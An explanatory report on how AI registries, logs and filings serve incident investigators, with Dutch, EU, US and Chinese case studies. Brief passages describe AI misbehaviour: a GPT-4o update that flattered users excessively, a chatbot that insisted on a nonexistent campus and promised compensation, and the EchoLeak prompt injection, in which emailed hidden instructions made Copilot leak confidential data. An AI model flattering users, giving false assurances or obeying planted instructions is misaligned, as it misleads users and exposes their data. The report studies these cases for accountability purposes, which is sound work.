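# Do AI system registries help investigators after an incident?

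## What registries record and what an investigator needs to know

An AI registry is an official list of AI systems, with a fixed set of fields for each one. The developer or user of a system fills in the fields, which usually cover its name, the organisation responsible for it, its purpose and the technology behind it. Each completed record is called an entry. Governments also call these lists "registers", "inventories" or "filing systems".

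Other industries had registries long before AI did. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the EU's chemicals regulation, which requires companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. It also cites the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices, which records an identifier, a model name and a version for each device. The paper compares these with company registration, which gives anyone with a grievance a named agent to serve with legal papers. Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish AI registers in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had counted 69 active lists worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

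Pi, Li and Singh (2026) observe in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that researchers have mostly judged registries by whether they make the use of AI more transparent. An investigator has the narrower task of finding out why a system refused a benefit, hit a pedestrian or leaked a file, usually from records that other people wrote for other purposes.

### Registries, incident databases, logs and documentation

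An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. *AI Incidents* (2025), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes near misses from hazards. In a near miss, something went wrong but luck or someone's intervention prevented harm, as when a driverless car runs a stop sign at an empty junction. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. For an investigator's purposes, near misses belong with incidents because both can have the same causes.

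Unlike an incident database, which lists harms, a registry lists systems whether or not anything has gone wrong with them. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can submit a report to, held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its founders chose the word "incident" because "accident" or "malfunction" would have excluded intentional harms. Such databases draw mainly on the general and trade press, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, so they usually contain an account of what happened but seldom the technical cause.

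A log is a time-stamped record, made automatically, of what a system received and did. It can cover a single request, whereas a registry entry describes the system in general. Technical documentation is the developer's account of how it built, trained and tested the system, and a registry entry often reads like a short extract from it. The logs and the full documentation normally stay with the companies involved, which may keep logs only briefly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to keep nothing by default.

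Two kinds of organisation can hold these records. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, or into service, under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the toolmaker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A city that writes and uses its own fraud-detection software is both.

A version is the particular model, settings and data in use on a given date. Each version needs its own name because a product can change a lot while keeping the same name. Ezell and colleagues give two examples. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users excessively. OpenAI could only offer a hypothesis about which of its changes had combined to cause this. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok raised alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to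 its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. A registry entry that listed only "GPT-4o" or "Grok" would have been the same before and after these changes.

### Four families of registry

China's internet regulator requires companies to file certain public-facing algorithms, such as those behind recommendation feeds. Public generative AI services go through a separate, stricter procedure called the large-model filing, which includes testing by the authorities. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a condition of market access. The regulator holds the detailed submission, and the public can read little beyond the developer's name and stated purpose.

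The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, meaning those used for purposes the Act lists as risky to health, safety or rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. Providers register a system before they put it on the market. Public authorities also register their use of it, but private deployers need not, according to a guide by the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy. Anyone will be able to read the database, except for entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a section that only the authorities can consult.

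City and government algorithm registers cover the systems that public bodies use, and anyone can see most of their contents. Registers differ in when entries are filed. The Scottish Government tells public bodies, in *Record your AI system*, to file an entry while a system is still under consideration and to keep it up to date. US federal agencies answer a questionnaire about their AI uses for each yearly release of the federal inventory. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that this inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

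Frontier-model notifications come from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. A developer tells an authority about the model, its safety measures or a serious incident, and for the most part only the authority reads the notification. Some of these notifications follow an incident and describe it, which sets them apart from the other three families. An ordinary registry entry describes a system and may predate any failure by years.

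### Seven questions for an investigation

An investigator who wants to explain an AI incident, and to stop the next one, has to answer seven questions:

1. Which system was it, and who is responsible for it?
2. Which version was running on the day?
3. What was the system for, and what data did it use?
4. What risks and test results did people know of beforehand?
5. What did the system receive and do in this case?
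6. What did the people and safeguards around it do?
7. Where else is the system in use?

The list condenses published work on what incident investigations need. Its most detailed source is Ezell and colleagues' framework for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. In this framework, an incident results from a chain of causes. Design choices, such as a badly worded system prompt, make a failure possible. Circumstances, such as a web page with hidden commands, trigger it. The agent then makes an error in what it notices, infers, decides or does.

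They argue that investigators need three kinds of information to find what failed. Activity logs contain the inputs, the outputs and any written reasoning in between. System documentation, along with access to the system itself when the harm is serious enough, shows how the developer built the system and what changed with each update. Information about the tools shows what the agent could access. They ask for the system's exact version because investigators need it to group incidents from the same system and to rerun the failure.

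Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the software around the model had failed to filter the malicious input and had let the data out, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them and complied anyway. These two faults have different remedies, and an investigator would need the logs and the record of the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

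CSET's list covers more topics in less detail. Dixon and Frase drew it from twelve AI databases and documents, and from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It includes the system's purpose, the organisations involved, the safeguards already in place and the number of people exposed, along with standard technical summaries of the system, the model and the training data. Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent investigation agency modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, because some facts do not come out in the initial report. These include how far a user trusted the system and relied on its output, and whether the same failure has happened elsewhere unnoticed. Questions 6 and 7 draw most heavily on this work.

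A third source is *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a short presentation to a workshop that the US standards institute NIST held in May 2026. It sorts the difficulty of understanding AI failures under "where", "when" and "why". Failures depend heavily on the setting in which a system runs. They can enter at many points in its life, including data updates and retraining. Observable behaviour also does not reveal its cause. That is a good argument for keeping the question about the version separate from the question about the system.

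None of this work tests its list on a set of completed investigations, so the case for the seven questions rests on reasoning and analogy with aviation and medicine. Other lists are longer. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria, mainly so that policymakers can compare incidents across countries. Seven questions are probably enough to work out why a system failed in a single incident.

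### An invented case: the refused loan

The following case is invented. On 3 March a bank in an EU country refuses a loan to a self-employed translator who has never missed a repayment. The bank bought its credit-scoring system from a software company. The table gives the answers a full investigation would reach and the records that would contain them.

| Question | Answer in the invented case | Where the answer lies |
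|---|---|---|
| 1. System and responsibility | A scoring product; the software company is the provider and the bank the deployer | The bank's purchase contract; the registry entry, for the provider |
| 2. Version | An update that the provider installed eight days earlier | The provider's change log |
| 3. Purpose and data | Predicts missed repayments from account history; the developers trained it mostly on salaried borrowers | The registry entry, in outline; the technical documentation, in full |
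| 4. Known risks and tests | Tests had shown more errors for people with irregular income | The provider's test reports; possibly a summary in the entry |
| 5. Input and output | Two months without invoices, which the system treated as two missed salaries; a score just under the bank's limit | The log |
| 6. People and safeguards | A loan officer could have overruled the score but saw only the number, with no reasons | The bank's procedures and case file; an interview with the officer |
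| 7. Other uses | Nine other lenders | The provider's customer list |

An investigator needs more than one row to explain the refusal. The update changed how the system treated gaps in income, the translator's account contained such gaps, and the officer had no way to see that the change had affected that account. A complete and accurate registry entry could still omit all three facts.

The translator also needs the bank to name the product before searching the EU database. The translator knows only the bank's name, and a search for it may well turn up nothing, because the provider registers the system and a private bank has no duty to register its use.

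### Three kinds of help

An entry can lead an investigator to a system by giving a name, a responsible organisation and perhaps a list of places where the system is in use. This helps with the first question and sometimes the seventh, and a four-line entry can do it well. It works best if the registry is linked to incident records, but so far such links are mostly proposals. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) complained that existing databases did not link the documentation of systems to later documentation of their failures. Four years later, Turri's presentation still listed linking registry entries to incident reports as an opportunity.

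An entry can also prove what an organisation declared, which bears on the third and fourth questions. Here the date of the entry matters as much as its content. Suppose the provider in the invented case had declared in January that its product worked equally well for all applicants, although its own test report from December showed otherwise. The declaration would be false, and that would make it more useful to the translator's lawyer, who could set it beside evidence of what the company knew. An entry can help in this way only if the registry asks about the matter, and few do. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from national and transnational lists covering 72 countries; only two of the lists had a field for risks, and only two had one for external evaluation. The old text must also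 survive. Each yearly release of the US federal inventory rewrites the last, and because systems have no lasting identifier, Das and colleagues had to match entries across years by software and by hand.

Reconstructing the failure is the hardest of the three, and it depends on the second, fifth and sixth questions. An entry written before an event cannot contain what the system received during it. At most, it can record which version was current, what logs exist and who supervises the output. Das and colleagues found that US entries often named who could review or correct a system's output but rarely explained how officials weighed that output against other evidence. A registry helps to reconstruct a failure only if it directs the investigator to records that someone else holds, and the investigator obtains them before the holder deletes them.

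### Who is asking

An entry's usefulness also depends on what other information its reader can obtain. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) makes the general point that no single form of documentation serves every group equally well.

A regulator can often read the non-public part of an entry and may have the power to demand logs and test reports. For a regulator, the registry is mainly an index for finding out whom to send the order to and, if the entries cover deployers, where else to halt the system. The regulator's main difficulty may be technical skill rather than access. Ezell and colleagues warn that the few bodies entitled to see confidential incident data may be unable to analyse it for lack of that skill.

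Courts need to know who is legally responsible, what that party declared and when, and whether the system caused the harm. Companies have little reason to volunteer any of this. In a 2026 note on why companies do not share their incidents, the AI Incident Database observes that companies understand the causes best, but that documenting a harm means documenting something others can sue over. Even a brief compulsory entry may therefore have some value as evidence if the company wrote it before the dispute began.

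Journalists and campaign groups see only the public part of a registry and cannot compel anyone to produce a log. They need leads, such as a supplier's name or the title of an impact assessment (a written study of the harm a system might do) that they can request. Peljto and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of Dutch registers by Nieuwenhuizen, in which oversight authorities and civil-society watchdogs found the published information of limited use. Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

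The person harmed by the decision often starts with the least information, not even knowing that an AI system was involved. They need to find out that it was, which organisation is responsible and how to contest the result. Every list that Das and Guha compared had a field for the responsible organisation, but only the US federal inventory had one for appeals, and agencies often left it empty.

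## Finding the entry: how often the system is registered at all

Investigators often find no entry for a system because nobody has filed one. The Dutch government launched a national Algorithm Register for public bodies in December 2022, and auditors and campaigners have tried to measure how many systems are missing from it.

### The counts of 2024

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433. In October 2024 the Court reported that 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register.

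The 433 include 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already stopped using. If those two groups do not overlap, about 125 systems were in regular use. Even if every registered system was among those 125, the register lacked more than four in five of them. Many of the gaps would matter little to someone investigating a harm, because about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But the organisations drew up the list themselves, so the survey would have missed any system that its users had forgotten or did not think of as AI.

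A lower figure comes from *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) by Open State, a Dutch foundation that campaigns for open government. On 2 December 2024, public bodies had labelled 286 of the register's 610 entries "impactful". The label broadly means that the algorithm affects residents directly, for example in a decision on a benefit or a parking fine. Open State put the true number of impactful algorithms at 16,000, so by that estimate the register listed less than 2% of them.

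Open State estimated the 16,000 figure by multiplying 1,600 public bodies by an average of ten such algorithms each, which was a guess by the developers of a Dutch human-rights impact assessment. If the average were two, the register would have been about 9% complete. Open State's direct counts are more reliable. Five of the 15 ministries had no entry, and only 114 of 342 municipalities had published one.

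The two percentages measure different things. The Court looked at AI systems in central government, while Open State looked at impactful algorithms of any kind at every level of government. Both suggest that a search for a particular system in 2024 would usually have failed.

### Growth since then

The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), on the government's Digital Government website, reports that more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 entries by April 2026. The ministry was aiming for 1,600 within the year. Some of the growth may be existing entries that moved, since Amsterdam merged its city register into the national one at the start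 of 2025.

These counts of entries do not give a new coverage rate. Even if all 1,300 entries were impactful, they would make up only 8% of Open State's rough total, and in 2024 fewer than half were. About two-thirds of the 1,600 public bodies still had no entries in the register. The fast-growing US federal inventory has the same limitation, since readers cannot tell from its totals how many systems the agencies left out.

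The Dutch government had promised a complete register in 2025. Ministries then set their own dates. The education ministry planned to register all its impactful algorithms by 1 July 2026, according to its *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025). The Ministry of Economic Affairs chose March 2026. The finance ministry chose 2025 for tax and customs and 2026 for the agency that pays benefits. On 12 June 2026, the interior ministry still listed filling the register as ongoing work.

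The finance ministry's figures are unusually helpful because they include a total. By mid-2025 the Tax Administration knew of 84 impactful algorithms. It had dealt with 39 and, after grouping some of them, had published 35 entries. So an investigator could have found fewer than half of the 84, some only under a shared entry.

In 2025 the interior ministry asked Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's internal auditor, to test the quality and completeness of the entries. In April 2026 Digital Government described this as a study of how organisations experience publication and how consistently they fill in the form. The findings were still to come. Such a study could assess the quality of existing entries without measuring how many are missing.

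### The student-grant checks at DUO

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents and checks whether they really do. For more than a decade, it used an algorithm to help choose whom to check. The algorithm was not in the register when the scandal about it broke, and the investigations that followed are well documented.

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a foundation specialising in algorithmic bias, describes how the checks worked. The algorithm gave every recipient of the grant a risk score on three criteria:

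- type of education, with vocational students scoring higher than university students;
- age, with younger students scoring higher;
- distance from the parents' address, with students who lived close by generally scoring higher.

DUO ranked the students by score. An employee went down the list for each region, looked up details such as housemates and floor area, and decided whom to investigate. Private contractors then visited those students' homes. If DUO concluded from the contractors' report that a student had misused the grant, it cut the grant and fined the student.

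In June 2023, journalists from the investigative platform Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher-education news agency reported that, according to lawyers, 367 of their 376 clients whom DUO had accused of misuse (97.6%) had a migration background. This was a strong reason to investigate further, but it was weak proof because accused students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who don't.

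Two members of parliament, Kwint and Leijten, promptly asked why the register contained no algorithm for student finance. Dijkgraaf, the education minister, answered that the register was still under development, that filling it carefully took time and staff, and that DUO was working on its entries (Kwint, Leijten and Dijkgraaf, *Vragen van de leden Kwint en Leijten*, 2023). He had already told DUO to select students at random until further notice.

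Auditdienst Rijk was already working on the case before the journalists published, because DUO had asked it in 2022 to examine the privacy safeguards around the checks. *Onderzoeksrapport DUO Beheersing privacyaspecten proces uitwonendencontrole* (2023) appeared that September. The auditors found that DUO had no written description of the database query that produced the scores, nor the standard report in which an agency explains how it built and applies a risk profile. They remarked that this made it difficult to account for the algorithm in the register. DUO was also still working out whether its risk profile counted as an algorithm. The auditors concluded that it did, using the Court of Audit's definition of an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer carries out.

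Algorithm Audit then examined the profile using two random samples of students, 387 from 2014 and 293 from 2017, and DUO's records of whom it had scored and visited in 2014 and 2019. The samples gave too little statistical support for using age or type of education as a sign of misuse, and some support for using distance from parents, but only for certain bands. Employees' choices of whom to visit also diverged from the risk scores. In 2014, students registered at zero kilometres from their parents had a risk score 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a home visit. Algorithm Audit thought this was probably because DUO's work instructions told staff to look for students living near their parents.

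The researchers relied on documents and workshops with DUO to reconstruct the profile's history. They could not tell whether they had received everything, and DUO said that some papers from thirteen years earlier no longer existed. The student data had survived better. Auditdienst Rijk had criticised DUO for not deleting or anonymising any data in this process since 2011, but that failure may well have helped the people who later had to reconstruct the process.

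Neither investigation could test the journalists' claim, because DUO did not record migration background. That required Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which supplied group-level figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow the students through each step. Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European migration background were:

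- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk label from the profile;
- 6.2 times as likely to be among those whom staff picked for a home visit;
- 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

Type of education and distance had been proxies for origin, and the manual selection had widened the disparity. Students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who filed objections with DUO, which broadly confirmed the lawyers' impression.

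The Dutch data protection authority later concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful, according to the IT news site Computable. The authority found no objective justification for the criteria and noted that DUO had never evaluated how the algorithm worked. DUO had checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, partly based on the algorithm's scores. The government set aside 61 million euros to repay fines and reclaimed grants.

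An entry would probably not have exposed any of this sooner. The three criteria had been public since 2012 in letters to parliament and also appeared in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about possible bias in them. An accurate entry would have listed the same criteria, and DUO could truthfully have added that ethnicity and nationality were not among them. The disparity became measurable only when someone combined DUO's files with data DUO did not have.

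Preparing an entry might have done more good than publishing it, because DUO would have had to write down what its query did. The Dutch form also has a box for organisations that have carried out an impact assessment, which DUO could not honestly have ticked for this process.

### Why entries are missing

The simplest reason systems go unregistered is that Dutch public bodies have had no general legal duty to register them. In September 2025 the interior ministry decided against proposing one for the time being. It preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, and it expected other reforms to make registration more urgent. Ministers also lack authority over some bodies in their field. The education ministry could set a deadline for DUO, but it could only remind the independent agencies in its sector to publish their own algorithms.

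Agencies give a reason for leaving some systems out of the register. The interior ministry's Directorate-General for Digitalisation and Government Organisation (2025) told parliament that an agency may withhold an algorithm, or publish an entry without its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The agency must be able to justify the exception. The concern is reasonable but applies mostly to algorithms that select people for fraud checks, which can do serious harm when they go wrong. It would have been a poor argument in DUO's case because the criteria were already public.

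Organisations also rate the risk of their own systems. The EU AI Act places extra conditions on high-risk systems, and the Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify theirs as low risk. They had put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" class, but admitted that for more than half they had never weighed the opportunities against the risks. Because Dutch ministries give priority to registering high-risk and impactful systems, a low rating removes much of the pressure to register a system.

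An agency may not recognise that it has a system to register. The interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) responds to a study of how public service agencies use software to select cases for inspection. The researchers suspected that agencies had not identified all their risk-selection tools, partly because the line between ordinary sorting and risk profiling is hard to draw. DUO had the same difficulty in 2023. Algorithm Audit described DUO's profile as a simple rule-based formula with no machine learning, so a survey that asked only about AI could have missed it.

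The agencies interviewed in the same study said that they did not mention risk selection in their decisions, although some were preparing to, so people who received such a decision would have had no reason to search the register. The agencies also said that they did not keep the selections. The ministry saw this largely as a protection, because a deleted risk label cannot affect someone later, but it may also leave an investigator unable to find out why the software picked a particular person. The study was small, and the ministry warned against generalising from it.

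Ministers most readily cite a lack of staff, which is probably part of the explanation. The education ministry reported a shortage of IT specialists, especially at the agencies that carry out policy, which need the same people to modernise old systems. But extra staff would not have been enough at DUO, where nobody had written the underlying documentation.

### When a missing entry is evidence

If an agency used a system and did not register it, the missing entry may itself count against the agency. How much it counts depends on how complete the registry is.

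An investigator learns almost nothing about an agency from a missing entry when even careful agencies register few of their systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful agencies register 10% of their systems and careless agencies 2%. A search would then fail for 90% of the careful agencies' systems and 98% of the careless agencies' systems. If careful agencies instead registered 95% and careless agencies 50%, a search would fail for 5% and 50% of their systems, so a missing entry would be ten times as common among careless agencies. The Dutch register in 2024 was much closer to the first case.

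A missing entry shows a breach of law only if a duty to register covered the organisation and the system on the date in question, and no exemption applied. An investigator may be able to establish this fairly easily in China, where the services covered by the filing rules must file to gain market access. At DUO, the missing entry could not show a breach, because Auditdienst Rijk noted that the algorithm was not in the register but that the law did not yet require it to be.

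The lack of a privacy assessment was much more damaging. European privacy law requires an organisation to assess how high-risk data processing affects the people concerned, and Auditdienst Rijk pointed out that this duty covers fraud investigations. DUO had never made such an assessment for its grant checks, although its own compliance advisers had recommended one in late 2022. The minister argued that the requirement dated only from May 2018, six years after the algorithm came into use. That explains why DUO made no assessment at the start, but it still had none in 2023.

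A missing entry can also contradict an organisation's own declaration. The Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, reported in 2025 that it had completed its inventory and had registered the one impactful algorithm it used. If an investigator later found a second one that was in use during the inventory, the ministry would have to explain whether it had overlooked the algorithm or judged it harmless. Finding an unregistered algorithm at the Tax Administration in mid-2025 would have meant little, because the agency acknowledged that it still had dozens to publish.

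Deadlines also affect what a missing entry means. The education ministry's plan allowed for an impactful algorithm to be missing from its list in June 2026, but one missing in August meant the ministry had missed its own target. Missing that target broke a promise to parliament, which a court would probably give less weight than a breach of a statutory duty.

When an agency relies on an exemption, the investigator can ask for the justification the agency is supposed to have. A refusal or failure to provide one would be more informative than the missing entry. Before drawing any conclusion, it is worth searching the register again under the names of the procedure, the supplier and the parent organisation, because agencies sometimes cover several algorithms with one entry.

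A system missing from the registry may still appear in other lists. Privacy law requires organisations to keep a record of how they process personal data, and Auditdienst Rijk found DUO's grant checks in the agency's internal record. The education ministry had not yet published DUO's part of the record, so students could not read it. The entry was also listed under the name of the procedure for students living at home and away, so someone searching for an algorithm could easily have missed it.

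## Reading a Chinese algorithm filing

Dutch public bodies could legally leave an algorithm out of the register, but Chinese internet companies have been legally required to file certain algorithms since 1 March 2022, when rules on recommendation services took effect. The rules also set deadlines and give each entry a number, so an investigator starts with more information than anyone had in the DUO case.

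### Who files, and when

The rules are available in English in Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). They cover algorithms that generate content, recommend it to individuals, rank it, filter search results or dispatch work such as deliveries. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase. Companies instead rely on a separate regulation that lists services such as forums, chat groups, short video and livestreaming, according to Liu's article on the weaknesses of the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025).

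Whoever offers the service to the public must file. Liu notes that an outside developer who only designed the algorithm does not have to, so an entry may name the company that handles complaints but not the one that can answer technical questions. A second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning the generation of text, speech, images or virtual people. Under these rules, companies that supply the technology must file too, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026). Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and once for the version it sells to businesses.

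The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider registers itself with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It then files the algorithm, at the latest ten working days after launching the service.
2. The regulator has 30 working days to check that the papers are complete, issue a filing number and publish the entry.
3. The provider displays the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published entry.
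4. If any filed information changes, the provider has ten working days to update it. If the service closes, the provider has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

The third step is the most useful to someone who has been harmed, because users of a Chinese app can copy the filing number from the app itself. The translator in the invented loan case had to get the scoring product's name from the bank.

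Timing is a weak point. The two deadlines add up to 40 working days, so a service can run lawfully for about eight weeks before the public can read anything about its algorithm. Pi and colleagues describe registration as a condition of market access, which fits the stricter large-model filing better than the algorithm filing.

A provider that fails to file or update its filing gets a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,400). A provider that files false material or hides relevant facts loses its filing and risks the same fine. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but suspending updates might do real harm to its business.

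### What anyone can read

The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, describes a score that adds up "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

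The video platform Youku reproduces its filed algorithms on its own site, in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. Each has seven fields:

- name;
- type;
- filing number;
- basic principle;
- operating mechanism;
- where the platform uses it;
- purpose.

The purpose field for the personalised recommendation algorithm reads only "to show users audiovisual content". The basic principle field is a little more informative because it lists gender, age, region, viewing history and search history as inputs. A parent or journalist could at least learn from this that a child's age may affect what the platform recommends.

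Some of Youku's other entries are more informative than their reputation suggests. According to the entry for its popular-searches chart, the platform counts the previous day's searches and publishes the top 30 terms, which an outsider could partly test by watching the chart. According to the content moderation entry, software alone decides high-confidence cases, and the rest go to human reviewers. An investigator looking into a wrongly deleted video would learn that a person may never have seen it. The entry for Youku's film-finding chatbot describes two components, both made by fine-tuning a large language model, but does not name the model.

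None of these entries has a field for the version, known errors or test results. According to the recommendation entry, the platform also continually adjusts the model in response to what users do, so the model may change from day to day.

### What only the regulator holds

The public page shows only part of the filing. Most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from a user manual for companies, with screenshots of the form, that the regulator published in February 2022. The newsletter Pekingnology went through the manual field by field in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*. Companies enter their registration details and monthly active users, then list the products that use the algorithm and those products' functions. For the algorithm, they give a version number and launch date, state whether the inputs include biometric or identity data, and write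 a description of up to 200 characters. They also upload a security self-assessment.

The version number matters most here because the public entries lack one. If a provider treats each new version as a change to the filed information, the regulator could work out roughly which version was running on a given day. This would be of little help with an algorithm that keeps learning under one version number.

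How much a filing discloses about training data is less certain. Sheehan and Du read the form as asking for the name and source of every dataset used to train the model, both open-source and self-built, but Pekingnology noted that a company could leave this whole section blank. The manual has no screenshots of the parts on the algorithm's "strategy" and on its risks and how the provider prevents them. It also doesn't specify what a self-assessment must contain, so Sheehan and Du thought these reports could range from cursory to comprehensive.

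Officials who review the filings must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. They do not appear to receive the code, and they may struggle to understand what they do receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator.

Under the same rules, providers must preserve network records as the law requires and give officials technical and data support during an inspection. These duties are more useful for an investigation than the form. If the regulator can get a log at all, it would be through such an inspection.

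### The large-model filing

The 2023 rules on generative AI mention only a security assessment and the ordinary algorithm filing, but in practice the regulator developed a much more demanding process, the large-model filing, which public chatbots and image generators must pass before going online. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reconstructs this process from official documents and spring 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers considered the ordinary filing largely a formality.

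The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. The company collects a form from the provincial internet regulator, assesses its own model, and submits the documents along with test accounts. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model. If the model falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. The national regulator then does its own review and either issues a number or sends the company back to the start. A company cannot exactly fail, as one lawyer told Bit Wise, but it can keep repeating this process for a long time.

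The main attachments are:

- a security self-assessment;
- the service agreement for users;
- the rules that staff follow when they label training data;
- a list of blocked keywords;
- a set of test questions.

The Guangzhou guide also calls for two kinds of test account, one with the provider's added review filters switched on and one without them. These accounts are a better diagnostic tool than anything in the ordinary filing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in public, an official could put the same question to both accounts. A bad answer from both would suggest that the filters missed it, while a bad answer from only the unfiltered account would suggest that the filters had malfunctioned during the incident. But the accounts would have to run the same version as the public service, and the guide does not commit companies to keeping them available after approval.

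Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected "content security", which in China includes political content, to be central to the tests. A model could do very well on such tests and still invent facts.

Services that use a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure, called registration, which doesn't require a security assessment report. According to the regulator's figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed the full filing and 435 applications had registered by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports 72 more filings and 49 more registrations for March and April, which brings the totals to 868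 filings and 530 registrations by the end of April.

The lists contain only successful filings, so a missing model may be awaiting approval, being corrected or not meant for the public. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had been filed. Bit Wise notes that academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and perhaps never intended to put them online.

### The campus that did not exist

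The best-known case in which a filing mattered began on 29 June 2025, when a man asked a chatbot about applying to a college. The chatbot gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information proved false. After he pasted in admissions details from the college's website, it said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, 2026), first written for the *People's Court Daily*, gives the fullest account.

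He did so on 25 July, according to a later report in the same newspaper, which describes the college as a vocational one in Yunnan. He asked for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the answer had misled him and that the company owed him what its chatbot had promised.

The court dismissed the claim. It announced the ruling on 29 December 2025, and the national press reported it in January 2026. Neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding commitment, and that the company had not used the chatbot to make the promise on its behalf.

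The court classed the chatbot as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply to the wrong answer and the user had to show that the company was at fault. The judges said a provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and take the technical measures usual in the industry to make answers more accurate, though it need not guarantee that they are correct. This company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents for the model to draw on. The court found that the company was not at fault, and added that the user had offered no evidence of any loss and that the answer had not materially affected his decisions about applying.

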